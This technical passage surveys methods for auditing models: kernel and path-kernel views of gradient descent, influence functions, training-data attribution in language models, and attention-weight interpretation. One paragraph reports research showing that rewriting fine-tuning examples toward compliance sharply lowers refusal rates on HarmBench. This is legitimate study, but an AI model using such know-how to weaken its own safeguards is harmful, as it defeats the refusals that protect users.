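A kernel machine compares a new input with every training case, multiplies each similarity by a fixed coefficient for that case and adds up the results. Pedro Domingos argued in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) that any model trained by gradient descent with very small steps has approximately this form. The similarity is the path kernel, which is the tangent kernel added up over the whole run, and the coefficient is an average of the case's error during training. The model's output is approximately this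 weighted sum plus its initial prediction. Domingos concluded that deep networks in effect memorize their training data and that this makes their parameters much easier to interpret.

However, the coefficient depends on the new input, because the average gives more weight to moments when the training case's tangent kernel with that input was large. Suppose a training case has an error of 2 in the first half of training and 1 in the second. Its tangent kernel with input A is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, and its tangent kernel with input B is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. Both inputs have the same path kernel with the case, but the case's coefficient is 2 for A and 1 for B.

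Domingos concedes the point but considers the coefficients similar enough to those of an ordinary kernel machine. Courtois and colleagues find the coefficients' dependence on the new input "difficult to interpret" and note that only the network's rate of change at a given moment is exactly a kernel machine. Their objection seems right. If coefficients may vary freely with the new input, practically any function can be written in this form, so an auditor learns nothing from the form alone. The sum over training steps remains useful. Its terms are the movements from errors, which reached −7.44 and 10.24 in the table.

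Domingos's theorem also assumes vanishingly small steps, whereas real training uses larger steps on random batches. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the theorem to four common training rules, including Adam, with an error proportional to the learning rate. The extended formula gives the network's output averaged over the random choice of batches. This helps explain how networks generalize, but an auditor has to explain a single network that saw its batches in one particular order.

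### Linear layers as attention over the training run

When a single linear layer is trained by gradient descent, its final weight matrix exactly equals its initial matrix plus a sum of products, one for each time a training case passed through the layer. Each product multiplies the input that reached the layer by an error signal, which is the learning rate times the direction in which the layer's output should have moved. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* that researchers have known this since the 1960s.

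The layer's output for a new input is then its initial output plus a weighted sum of stored error signals. Each error signal is weighted by the inner product of the new input and the input stored with that signal. This has the structure of attention in a transformer, except that the weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. In the one-parameter example, two steps store the inputs 1, 2, 1 and 2 with error signals of 0.1, 0.3, 0.03 and 0.16. For a new input of 2, the weights are 2, 4, 2 and 4, and the sum is again 2.1.

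Irie and colleagues used these weights to show which training cases small image classifiers and language models drew on. The rewriting still leaves much unexplained for an audit, because the weights it gives are on error signals, which depend on the outcomes, the other layers and everything the network had learned by then. In a deep network, each linear layer has its own list of weights, and the lists don't combine into one list for the final output. The weights also aren't unique, since other sets of stored pairs produce the same matrix, although Irie and colleagues note that their set has the advantage of referring to actual training cases.

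Storage is the other problem, because each pass over a case adds another pair. A run of 100,000 steps with 200 cases per step stores 20 million pairs, even if the data set has only 1,000 cases. For a layer with 200 inputs and 200 outputs, the pairs contain 8 billion numbers, compared with 40,000 in the layer's matrix.

### Training without the outcomes

If the weights' dependence on the outcomes is a problem, a developer can remove it by keeping the outcomes out of training. In *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, Allerbo and Schön (2026) train a network on random numbers in place of the true outcomes and compute the observation weights during training. Afterward, they multiply the weights by the true outcomes to get predictions. Their rule for when to stop training doesn't use the outcomes either. It aims to make predictions for new inputs vary about as much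 as the outcomes would.

The resulting weights depend only on the inputs and the random numbers, so changing a past outcome by 1 changes the prediction by exactly that observation's weight, as in linear regression. The method also covers classifiers trained on log-loss, where the weighted outcomes give a probability directly instead of log-odds.

The predictions were about as good as those of ordinary training on most of the data sets:

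| Data | Measure | Trained with outcomes | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Small colour photographs | Accuracy | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Energy use in steel production | Variance explained | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Computer run times | Variance explained | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Superconductor temperatures | Variance explained | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| City power consumption | Variance explained | 0.69 | 0.68 |

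These are medians over ten random samples of 500 training cases, for networks with one hidden layer. The comparison somewhat favours training without outcomes, because a fifth of the ordinary networks' cases were held out to decide when to stop training. It is also weak evidence about larger networks. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that the best networks clearly outperform kernels fixed at random starting parameters, which suggests that features shaped by the outcomes are useful. Random forests, whose splits normally depend on the outcomes, did much worse without them, with accuracy on the digits falling from 0.83 to 0.29.

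Allerbo and Schön do not recommend the method for practical use. Every new input has to be present during training, because the recursion must update that input's weights at each step. The weights also explain the network trained without outcomes, so they can't be used as the weights of a network that a developer has already deployed. Their experiment is more relevant to choosing a model than to auditing one.

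### What the method costs

The telescoping model needs the output gradient of every training case and every new case at every step. In the digit test, a run of 5,000 steps took about 15 minutes on a graphics processor, including computing all the gradients. Runs of 100,000 steps on similar images took about five hours. Jeffares and colleagues expect the computation to be impractical for very large networks and data sets without further approximations.

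The computational load is manageable for small forecasting models. In the volatility network of Czasonis and colleagues, for example, the gradients for the first training set are about 15 million numbers per step, and the program can discard them after updating the weights.

One option that needs less computation is to estimate the kernel during training. *Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) describes an algorithm that takes one random sample of the kernel at each step and averages it with earlier samples, which makes training take about 2.5 times as long. The algorithm is meant to balance the loss terms in networks that solve physics equations. To recover observation weights, an auditor would also need the kernel between training cases and new inputs, and the running average would blur the differences between steps that the recursion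 relies on.

Another approach skips the training path and uses only the tangent kernel at the final parameters. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) does this for a network that predicts the critical temperature of superconductors, to estimate how much each known material influences a prediction. The approach replaces the trained network with a linear model whose features are the output gradients. The last-layer kernel is one part of this full tangent kernel, because the gradient with respect to the last layer's coefficients is the list of features entering that layer. Using the full kernel includes the earlier layers without requiring any record of training, but it assumes that the final kernel is a fair description of the whole run.

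### When to use it and what to keep

The last-layer method is the better choice when the auditor has only the final parameters and the training data, when the forecast averages many networks, or when the auditor only needs to know which past periods the network treats as similar to the present.

The whole-run method is preferable when a suspicious case may have affected the model through its earlier layers, or when training stopped well before the last layer reached its best fit. In the earlier example, where training of the last layer stopped early, the features are fixed, so the tangent kernel is constant and the recursion would recover the true weights that ridge regression failed to recover.

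Auditors can also use the recovered weights to spot unusual inputs. Jeffares and colleagues compared neural networks to boosted trees on housing and other tabular data. Unlike the weights in a single tree, a network's tangent kernel has no upper limit. As the share of atypical test cases rose, the networks' kernel values became more extreme, and their accuracy fell faster than the trees' did. Very large weights for a new case therefore suggest that it lies outside the range of data the network can handle.

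To run the recursion, the auditor needs:

- the initial parameters, and either the parameters at every step or everything required to repeat the run exactly
- the training cases as the network saw them, including any random alterations
- the cases in each batch, in order
- the loss and how it was scaled, and the learning rate at every step
- the training rule and its settings, including momentum and weight decay
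- the random choices made by methods such as dropout

The recursion depends on the training rule. With momentum, each step also repeats part of the earlier steps, so an old error can keep moving a prediction, sometimes in the opposite direction from before. Weight decay shrinks the parameters at every step, which also shrinks the effect of earlier cases. Jeffares and colleagues give versions of the recursion for momentum, for weight decay, and for Adam combined with weight decay.

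Saving the parameters at every step is practical for a small network. The volatility network has 92,500 parameters and trains for 5,000 steps, which takes just under 2 gigabytes. If the developer kept only the training settings, the auditor can repeat the run and compare the final parameters with the deployed ones. If they differ, the recovered weights belong to a similar network, not the one under audit. Occasional checkpoints are not enough for the exact recursion, but they allow rougher estimates of influence.

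## Estimating the influence of training examples in language models

Language models are too large for exact observation weights. The biggest model in the November 2026 experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues is small by commercial standards, with 356 million parameters and 146 million training sentences. Storing one gradient per sentence for a single training step would still take about 200 petabytes. The recursion over the training run would also need a table of about 2 × 10¹⁶ entries, one for every pair of sentences.

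The last-layer method needs less storage, but language models learn to predict the next word with log-loss, which rules out weights on the outcomes. Unless the developer built attribution into the model, auditors can only estimate the effects of removing training examples. They pick a text, called the query, and estimate how much higher the model's loss on it would be if a given training example had been missing. The loss is the negative logarithm of the text's probability, so a higher loss means that the model gives the text a lower probability. Researchers mostly use these estimates to rank training examples.

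### Deriving the influence function

Deleting an example changes its weight in the total loss from 1 to 0. The influence function calculates the effect of a tiny change in that weight and extrapolates to a full deletion.

Suppose training has minimized the total loss, so its gradient is zero. Now add a small extra weight ε to one example, whose own loss has the gradient g. The parameters θ have to shift until the new total gradient is zero again. For a small ε, the shift changes the old total gradient by H × (change in θ), and the extra weight adds ε × g. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the total loss curves around the trained parameters. Setting the sum to zero gives

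change in θ = −ε H⁻¹g

A deletion corresponds to ε = −1, so the parameters move by about H⁻¹g. Multiplying by the gradient of the query's loss, q, gives the estimate:

change in the query's loss ≈ q′H⁻¹g

A positive value means that deleting the example would make the query less likely, so the example supported it.

The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. It also assumes that the effect of deleting an example can be extrapolated linearly from a tiny change in its weight in the loss, and that retraining would end at the nearby minimum. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate the first assumption, because developers stop training early and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The standard remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature so that H has an inverse, but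 this moves the estimate away from the effect of a deletion.

### Why the estimate is too small in the three-case example

The straight-line assumption can fail even when training reaches an exact minimum, as in the three-case regression. The quantity of interest is the prediction at (2, 1), so q is (2, 1). The loss is half the squared error, and the first case's fitted value of 4/3 exceeds its outcome by 1/3, so its gradient g is (1/3, 0). H is X′X, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so H⁻¹g is (2/9, −1/9). The estimated rise in the prediction is 2 × 2/9 − 1/9 = 1/3.

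The formula uses the curvature of all three cases, but retraining uses only the two that remain. Without the first case, H has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The same calculation then gives a parameter change of (2/3, −1/3) and the true rise of 1. The first case was holding its own coefficient in place, which is why it has a high leverage of 2/3. The error grows with the share of the case's weight that is removed:

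| Share of the first case's weight removed | Estimated rise | True rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.033 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 100% | 0.333 | 1.000 |

The estimates of 1/3, 0 and −1/3 still rank the three cases correctly because all three have the same leverage. When leverage is unequal, the ranking can be wrong too. Most sentences in a large corpus probably have little leverage, but a sentence that is the model's only source for something is likely to have more, and auditors are often looking for such sentences.

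### Approximating the curvature

For a model with 356 million parameters, H has about 10¹⁷ entries, too many to compute or invert in full. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three substitutes.

GradSim ignores curvature and scores an example by how closely its gradient matches the query's. It takes the least compute of the methods because it needs only one gradient per example. In the three-case example, it gives scores of 2/3, 1/3 and −1, while the true effects are 1, 0 and −1. The second case gets a positive score, although deleting it changes nothing, because GradSim omits the curvature that would correct for the overlap between cases.

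TrackStar estimates the curvature from how gradient entries vary together across training examples, which takes an extra pass over the data. It also gives less weight to the directions that dominate the queries' gradients, which would otherwise dominate the scores.

K-FAC approximates the Hessian itself, one layer at a time. The gradient of a linear layer combines the layer's inputs with the error signals at its outputs. K-FAC treats the inputs and error signals as independent, so it can replace one large matrix with two smaller ones. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from 18 trillion to 18 million. K-FAC takes one extra pass, and a refinement called EK-FAC adds another. The two methods ranked sentences almost identically in a small test.

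All three need the final parameters and the training data, but no record of training. In these experiments, all three compress the gradients and scale each one to length 1. The scaling stops a few examples with very large gradients from topping every list. It also means the score no longer estimates how much the loss would change.

The same method can give different results depending on how it is applied. Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC in three ways that save memory differently. Two of them ranked sentences almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Their correlations with the third were between 0.20 and 0.75. The test covered only 16 queries per grammatical pattern, but it is a good reason for an audit report to give the software version and settings as well as the method's name.

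### Using checkpoints or the whole run

TracIn, a method from 2020, uses saved checkpoints instead of curvature. At each checkpoint, it takes the dot product of the example's gradient and the query's gradient and multiplies it by the learning rate. It then adds up the results across checkpoints. The sum approximates how much training on the example lowered the query's loss at the time, but it leaves out how later training changed that effect.

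In the one-parameter model f = θx, for example, the case with input 1 raised the prediction for a new input of 2 by 0.2 in the first training step. But leaving that case out of only the first step lowers the prediction after two steps by just 0.1, from 2.1 to 2.0, because the second step makes up half of the shortfall. Each further step halves the remaining difference.

Unrolling methods follow a training example's effect through all later training steps. MAGIC replays the whole training run and differentiates the query's loss through it. SOURCE approximates this by splitting the run into segments and using a few checkpoints from each. AdamW-influence works backwards through a recorded run and accounts for AdamW, the optimizer used to train most language models.

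In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested these methods against retraining. They fine-tuned three language models on 512 short texts, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out a different text each time. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the measured changes in loss, and the time each method took to score 64 queries on one high-end GPU.

| Method | Access needed besides training data | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
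|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | Final parameters | 0.523, 34 s | 0.332, 289 s | 0.374, 368 s |
| EK-FAC | Final parameters | 0.664, 17 s | 0.434, 447 s | 0.402, 3,444 s |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints and training settings | 0.773, 846 s | 0.275, 28,026 s | Too little disk space |
| MAGIC | Everything needed to replay the run | 0.833, 1,265 s | Too little memory | Too little memory |
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | Gradients and optimizer state at every step | 0.845, 1,137 s | Too little memory | Too little memory |
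| AdamW-influence, sampled gradient entries | As above | 0.762, 28 s | 0.639, 103 s | 0.633, 170 s |

Access to the training run clearly helps, and sampling the gradients keeps the computation manageable. But the test was easy for unrolling because training lasted only 16 steps at a low learning rate.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors in influence estimates based on the training run. The largest avoidable error comes from assuming the wrong optimizer. TracIn and most unrolling methods assume plain gradient descent, even for models trained with AdamW. In a test on GPT-2, estimates from an unrolling method that assumes gradient descent had a correlation of 0.480 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.842 for AdamW-influence.

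Most of the remaining error comes from treating each step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the model saw the example, so estimates are least reliable for examples seen early in a long run. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the correlation of AdamW-influence fell from 0.665 to 0.276 when the learning rate rose from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁶. Deng and colleagues also derive an error measure that an auditor can compute from the original run without retraining. It had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error.

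### Do the top-ranked examples have the property in question?

An auditor can't tell from a high correlation with retraining whether the examples at the top of a list are relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by controlling what the models could learn from.

They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every training sentence in which they could detect it. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, from the same starting parameters. They paired each correct test sentence with a near miss, such as "The boy hurt himself" with "The boy hurt herself". They kept only the pairs where the full model preferred the correct sentence and the filtered model didn't, because the removed sentences presumably taught the full model that distinction. Finally, they scored a sample of 5 million training sentences and counted how many of the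 ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

The score was a contrast, meaning the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on the near miss. Whatever the two sentences have in common largely cancels out. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). These are the results for the largest:

| Pattern | Accuracy, full and filtered model | Pairs kept | Top-ten share, GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
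|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98% and 91% | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86% and 54% | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 59% and 45% | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75% and 50% | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the researchers counted how many of the top ten sentences named both Warsaw and Poland. At most 35% did for the model trained on the general corpus, and at most 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. Both rates are still far above chance, because the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only about 1% of either corpus.

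The percentages are rough. The filter for the question pattern missed 38% of the real cases in a hand-checked sample, and 38% of the sentences it picked weren't real cases. The result for "himself" rises from 30% to 46% if the researchers adjust for sentence length when comparing the probabilities a model assigns to sentences. They also trained only one model per setting, so the results don't show how much the lists would change with a different random seed.

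### Indirectly relevant examples

Many of the other sentences in the top ten were related to the query. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can support "the boy hurt himself" without containing a reflexive pronoun. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten under K-FAC named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23" made up 22%, overlapping with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to gradient scaling, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

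An indirectly relevant sentence isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may have helped the model. The experiment checked whether the top ten sentences had the property, but did not retrain the model without them to see whether they mattered.

The filtering shows that a model's knowledge of a fact can be spread widely across its training data, so deleting the obvious sources doesn't guarantee that the model will lose it. The full model trained on the general corpus knew 113 of the facts tested. After the researchers removed the sentences they found that named both entities, and many that named only one, the new model still got 61 of those 113 right. The filter may have missed sentences that used other names, and a model can also guess an answer from related facts.

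### Comparison with keyword search

BM25 is a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It is a useful baseline for influence scores because it doesn't use the model. If both methods find the same examples, the influence scores add little beyond keyword search.

In the controlled evaluation, all of BM25's top ten examples for "himself" had the property, compared with 30% for K-FAC. BM25 had an advantage here because the researchers also identified these sentences by looking for the pronouns. It matched the best influence method on the question pattern and did worse on the other two patterns and on facts. The contrast put it at a disadvantage on facts, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 was effectively searching for "France". It did much better with the correct sentence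 alone.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, also found keyword search hard to beat. Their method, DABGO, trains one copy of the model to make the query more likely and another to make it less likely, then finds the training texts whose loss differs most between the copies. To a first approximation, this is an unsigned influence function with a very simple curvature estimate, so the score doesn't show whether a text made the query more or less likely.

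To compare methods, Berdoz and colleagues took one training step on the texts each method ranked highest and measured how much the query's probability changed. With only the top text from a Wikipedia corpus, the change was 159% for BM25, 134% for DABGO, 4% for a version of TrackStar and 2% for a random text. With the top ten, it was 78% for DABGO and 57% for BM25. This test favours methods like DABGO, which estimate almost the same quantity, so the researchers also retrained a small model of literary texts without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages. Removing the passages DABGO ranked highest raised the loss most, but the researchers tried this for only four generated texts.

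### Different methods give different lists

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on models fine-tuned from seven base models for five tasks. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. Each method ranked the same 1,000 training documents.

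Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, almost regardless of the base model. Those from gradient methods and embedding methods were almost uncorrelated. Even within the gradient family, influence functions and simpler gradient comparisons produced full rankings that barely agreed.

The methods agreed more on a narrower question, which of two documents matters more. Within a family, one method's scores often predicted another's ranking of the pair more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across families, only word overlap and embeddings predicted each other's rankings more than 65% of the time. This test is lenient because it fits the prediction separately for each query, so it can count a reversed ranking as agreement.

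Methods for estimating influence measure different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is wrong. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. An auditor can guard against suspicion of this by naming the method before seeing any results.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples

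If influence scores estimate removal effects, deleting the highest-scoring examples should change the model's behaviour more than deleting random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this for abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer) in four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that supposedly helped or harmed abstention most, and intervened on 2.5% of the fine-tuning data at a time.

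Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses had much larger effects. Abstention rose when the new responses declined to answer and fell when they answered. These effects were also larger than those of rewriting random examples.

Another experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave similar results. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.841. Deleting the supposedly helpful examples lowered the score to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the helpful examples to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631. On another benchmark, rewriting random examples lowered the score almost as much (to 0.346) as rewriting the selected ones (to 0.334), so part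 of the effect comes from the rewriting itself.

The influence scores identified examples whose content could steer the model, but they did not reliably predict the effect of deleting those examples. A high score is therefore not enough for an auditor to conclude that the model would have behaved differently without the example.

### Software and computing time

Several free libraries implement these methods. Bergson, which Sindlinger and colleagues used, includes TrackStar, K-FAC, SOURCE and MAGIC. Kronfluence focuses on K-FAC and EK-FAC, and LogIX works with compressed gradients. The newer dattri-LLM can record gradients during a developer's normal training run without changes to the training code, which makes it easier to save the data AdamW-influence requires.

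In their own comparison, Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative. It was also the only one of the four tools that could run K-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. It processed 5.9 sequences of 512 tokens per second at that size, so a billion tokens would take about four days and a trillion more than ten years. Auditors of large models therefore have to score a sample or add many more processors. With a sample, a document's absence from the top of the list is evidence of low influence only if the document was scored.

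### A procedure for an auditor

1. **Choose the query.** Use the exact output under investigation, along with a few rephrasings. Check that the model really prefers it to the alternatives, since there is little point in searching for the source of something it hasn't learned. Write down the method and settings before looking at any results.

2. **Add a near miss.** If the output is "This drug is safe during pregnancy", the near miss could be "This drug is unsafe during pregnancy". Rank the training examples by the difference in influence, and keep the ranking for the original output as well. In the controlled evaluation, the contrast was essential for "himself" and "anymore", but made little difference for the other patterns and for facts.

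3. **Run a keyword search on the same documents.** Search for the output alone as well as for the contrast. Then have someone who doesn't know which method found which document sort the top results from both lists into direct evidence, indirect evidence and unrelated text. Including some random documents shows how often a reader sees a connection that isn't there.

4. **Retrain on a sample.** Remove the top-ranked examples and retrain, then do the same with equally many random examples of similar length and type. Keep the order of the remaining data the same and repeat both runs with several random seeds. If retraining the whole model is too expensive, repeat only the fine-tuning stage, or train a smaller model on part of the corpus and report that the result applies to that model. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments, including dozens of small models trained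 from scratch, would take about 730 hours on a single graphics processor.

If removing the top-ranked examples changes the output no more than removing random ones, the auditor can report the top-ranked examples as related training material, but not as the cause of the output.

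## Reading and correcting attention weights

A transformer computes its attention weights every time it runs, so anyone who can record its internal activity can read them exactly, whereas weights on training cases have to be derived or estimated. It is harder to determine how much the attention weights affect the output.

### How a head computes its weights

At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. It starts as a representation of the token at that position and changes from layer to layer. An attention head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. To update a position, the head takes the inner product of that position's query with every position's key and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax then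 exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive attention weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by these attention weights.

For example, suppose three positions have scores of 0, 1.1 and 0. The exponentials are about 1, 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, the output is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.

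Another matrix expands the output to the size of the hidden state, and the residual connection adds the result to the existing hidden state. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. BERT-base, an older language model that many attention studies use, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single text produces 144 attention patterns.

### Different patterns, same output

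The pattern (0.5, 0, 0.5) also gives an output of 2. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but it can get arbitrarily close. Every pattern of the form (p, 1 − 2p, p) gives 2, so the middle weight could be anything from 0 to 1. It is therefore wrong to conclude from the weight of 0.6 that the output depended on attending to the middle position, since the head could have given that position almost no weight and produced the same output.

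Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that such alternatives exist whenever a text is long enough. Write the expanded values as the rows of a table T, one row for each of the n positions. If the attention weights are a row a, the head's output is aT. Each row of T comes from a value with only d entries, where d is the head dimension, so at most d rows are linearly independent. When n is larger than d, there are at least n − d independent rows of numbers x for which xT = 0. Adding any of them to the weights leaves the output unchanged:

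(a + x)T = aT

The new weights must also sum to 1, so the entries of x must sum to 0. This adds one equation, leaving at least n − d − 1 independent directions. The new weights also can't be negative. Softmax weights are always positive, so adding a small enough multiple of x keeps them positive.

BERT's head dimension is 64, so for any text of 66 tokens or more, other attention weights would produce the same output. For a text of 512 tokens, the weights can change in at least 447 independent directions without affecting the output.

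The proof concerns what someone can infer from the output. An auditor who has recorded the pattern still knows which one the head used.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues propose splitting the attention weights a into a part that cancels out and a part that can affect the output. The part that cancels out is the projection of a onto the set of all x with xT = 0. Subtracting it from a leaves the effective attention. A singular value decomposition of T gives the directions to remove.

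In the example, T is the column (1, 2, 3), and the effective attention is the multiple of (1, 2, 3) that gives an output of 2. That is 2/14 × (1, 2, 3), or about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). The last position now has the largest weight, although the middle one had the largest raw weight. The effective weights sum to 0.86, and in other cases some can be negative.

Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention in BERT on Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical for short texts, as the proof implies, and their correlation fell as the texts got longer. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's middle layers attend heavily to the marker that separates sentences and suspected that this attention does nothing. This heavy attention to the marker disappears in the effective attention, which supports their suspicion.

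However, effective attention has a serious weakness as an explanation. It is the smallest set of weights (by sum of squares) that reproduces the head's output, so it depends only on the values and that output. For example, with the same values, the raw pattern (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) gives an output of 1.15. The first position contributes 0.9 of this, but its effective weight is only 0.08, the lowest of the three.

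Raw weights also predict the effect of an intervention better than effective weights do. If the middle value rises by 1 and the pattern (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) stays fixed, the output rises by 0.6, which matches the middle position's raw weight, not its effective weight of 0.29. An auditor who wants to know how much a position supplied should therefore multiply its raw weight by its value. This product is close to zero for a separator whose value is close to zero, so it identifies idle attention without hiding positions that matter.

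### Restoring weights that sum to one

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, object that weights are hard to interpret when they don't form a probability distribution. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only directions that don't affect the output and whose entries sum to 0, so the remaining weights still sum to 1.

| Raw pattern | Output | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
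|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 2 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.08, 0.16, 0.25 | 0.76, 0.33, −0.09 |

Efficient attention has another advantage. Adding 10 to every value only adds 10 to the output and leaves the efficient weights unchanged, but it would change the effective weights in the first row to 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36.

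Efficient weights can be negative, as in the last row of the table, although Naim and Asher claim to prove that they can't. Their proof by induction drops one weight and applies the result for shorter lists to the remaining weights, but that result requires the weights to sum to 1, and they no longer do. Efficient attention is therefore not always a probability distribution, so an auditor who uses it has to check for negative weights.

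### The role of the keys

The alternative attention patterns in Brunner and colleagues' proof are valid probabilities, but a head may be unable to produce them. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that a head computes its scores from query and key vectors with few entries. The table of scores for a whole text can therefore have at most as many linearly independent rows as a key has entries, which rules out many of the alternative patterns.

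Whether a head's output determines its attention pattern can depend on the keys. Suppose each key has one entry and the values are 1, 2 and 3. If the keys are 0, 1 and 0, every query gives a pattern of the form (p, 1 − 2p, p) and an output of 2, so the pattern is as ambiguous as before. If the keys are 1, 2 and 3, a larger query always shifts weight towards the larger values, so only equal weights give an output of 2.

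To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small transformer to classify film reviews and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of attention weights for each review in a sample. None of the alternatives could have come from keys with 64 entries. But they generated the alternatives at random, so the test doesn't rule out rarer ones that the head could produce. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues suggested, but still not unique.

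A developer can reduce the problem by using shorter keys or longer values. In one variant, Bhardwaj and colleagues gave each value 512 entries and added the heads' outputs together instead of concatenating them. The weights were then unique for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. With 64-entry keys, the variant classified 87.7% of reviews correctly, compared with 80.3% for the standard design. These were single-layer models. An auditor can't make such changes to a model already in use.

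### The dispute over attention as explanation

By the late 2010s, many papers displayed attention as a heat map over a text and presented the highlighted words as the reason for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this assumption in *Attention is not Explanation*. They used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word while updating a memory, with a single attention layer on top. The networks performed text classification, question answering and inference between sentences.

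Jain and Wallace first compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance, the gradient of the output with respect to the word and the change in the output after deleting it. For film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. For posts about hockey and baseball, it was below 0.15 on both measures. In a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65 on both data sets. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the low correlations, since its hidden state at one word can contain information from all the others.

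They then changed only the attention weights of the trained networks. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output, even when the original pattern had concentrated on a few words. For each text, they also searched for the pattern that differed most from the original while keeping the classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. In a negative film review, for example, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without affecting the prediction. They found such patterns for many texts in every data set. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words are enough to determine the diagnosis.

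Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but objected to their search for alternative attention weights. The search changed the weights separately from the parameters that compute them, so no actual model produced the alternative patterns. It also had a lot of freedom, because an average film review has 179 tokens and many combinations of 179 weights lead to the same single output number. Finally, finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

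Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned attention with equal weights. This made almost no difference on two sets of news texts, so they dropped both datasets because they thought attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't need it. The second test trains the same model from eight random seeds to see how much attention varies with the seed alone. Attention hardly varied on short film reviews, but for patients without diabetes it varied so much that the alternative attention patterns were less remarkable.

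The third test transfers the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights contain information about which words matter, they should help this network too. The fourth test trains a second complete model, the adversary, to make the same predictions as the original model with attention as different as possible. The table shows F1 scores, which measure accuracy and penalize both misses and false alarms.

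| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
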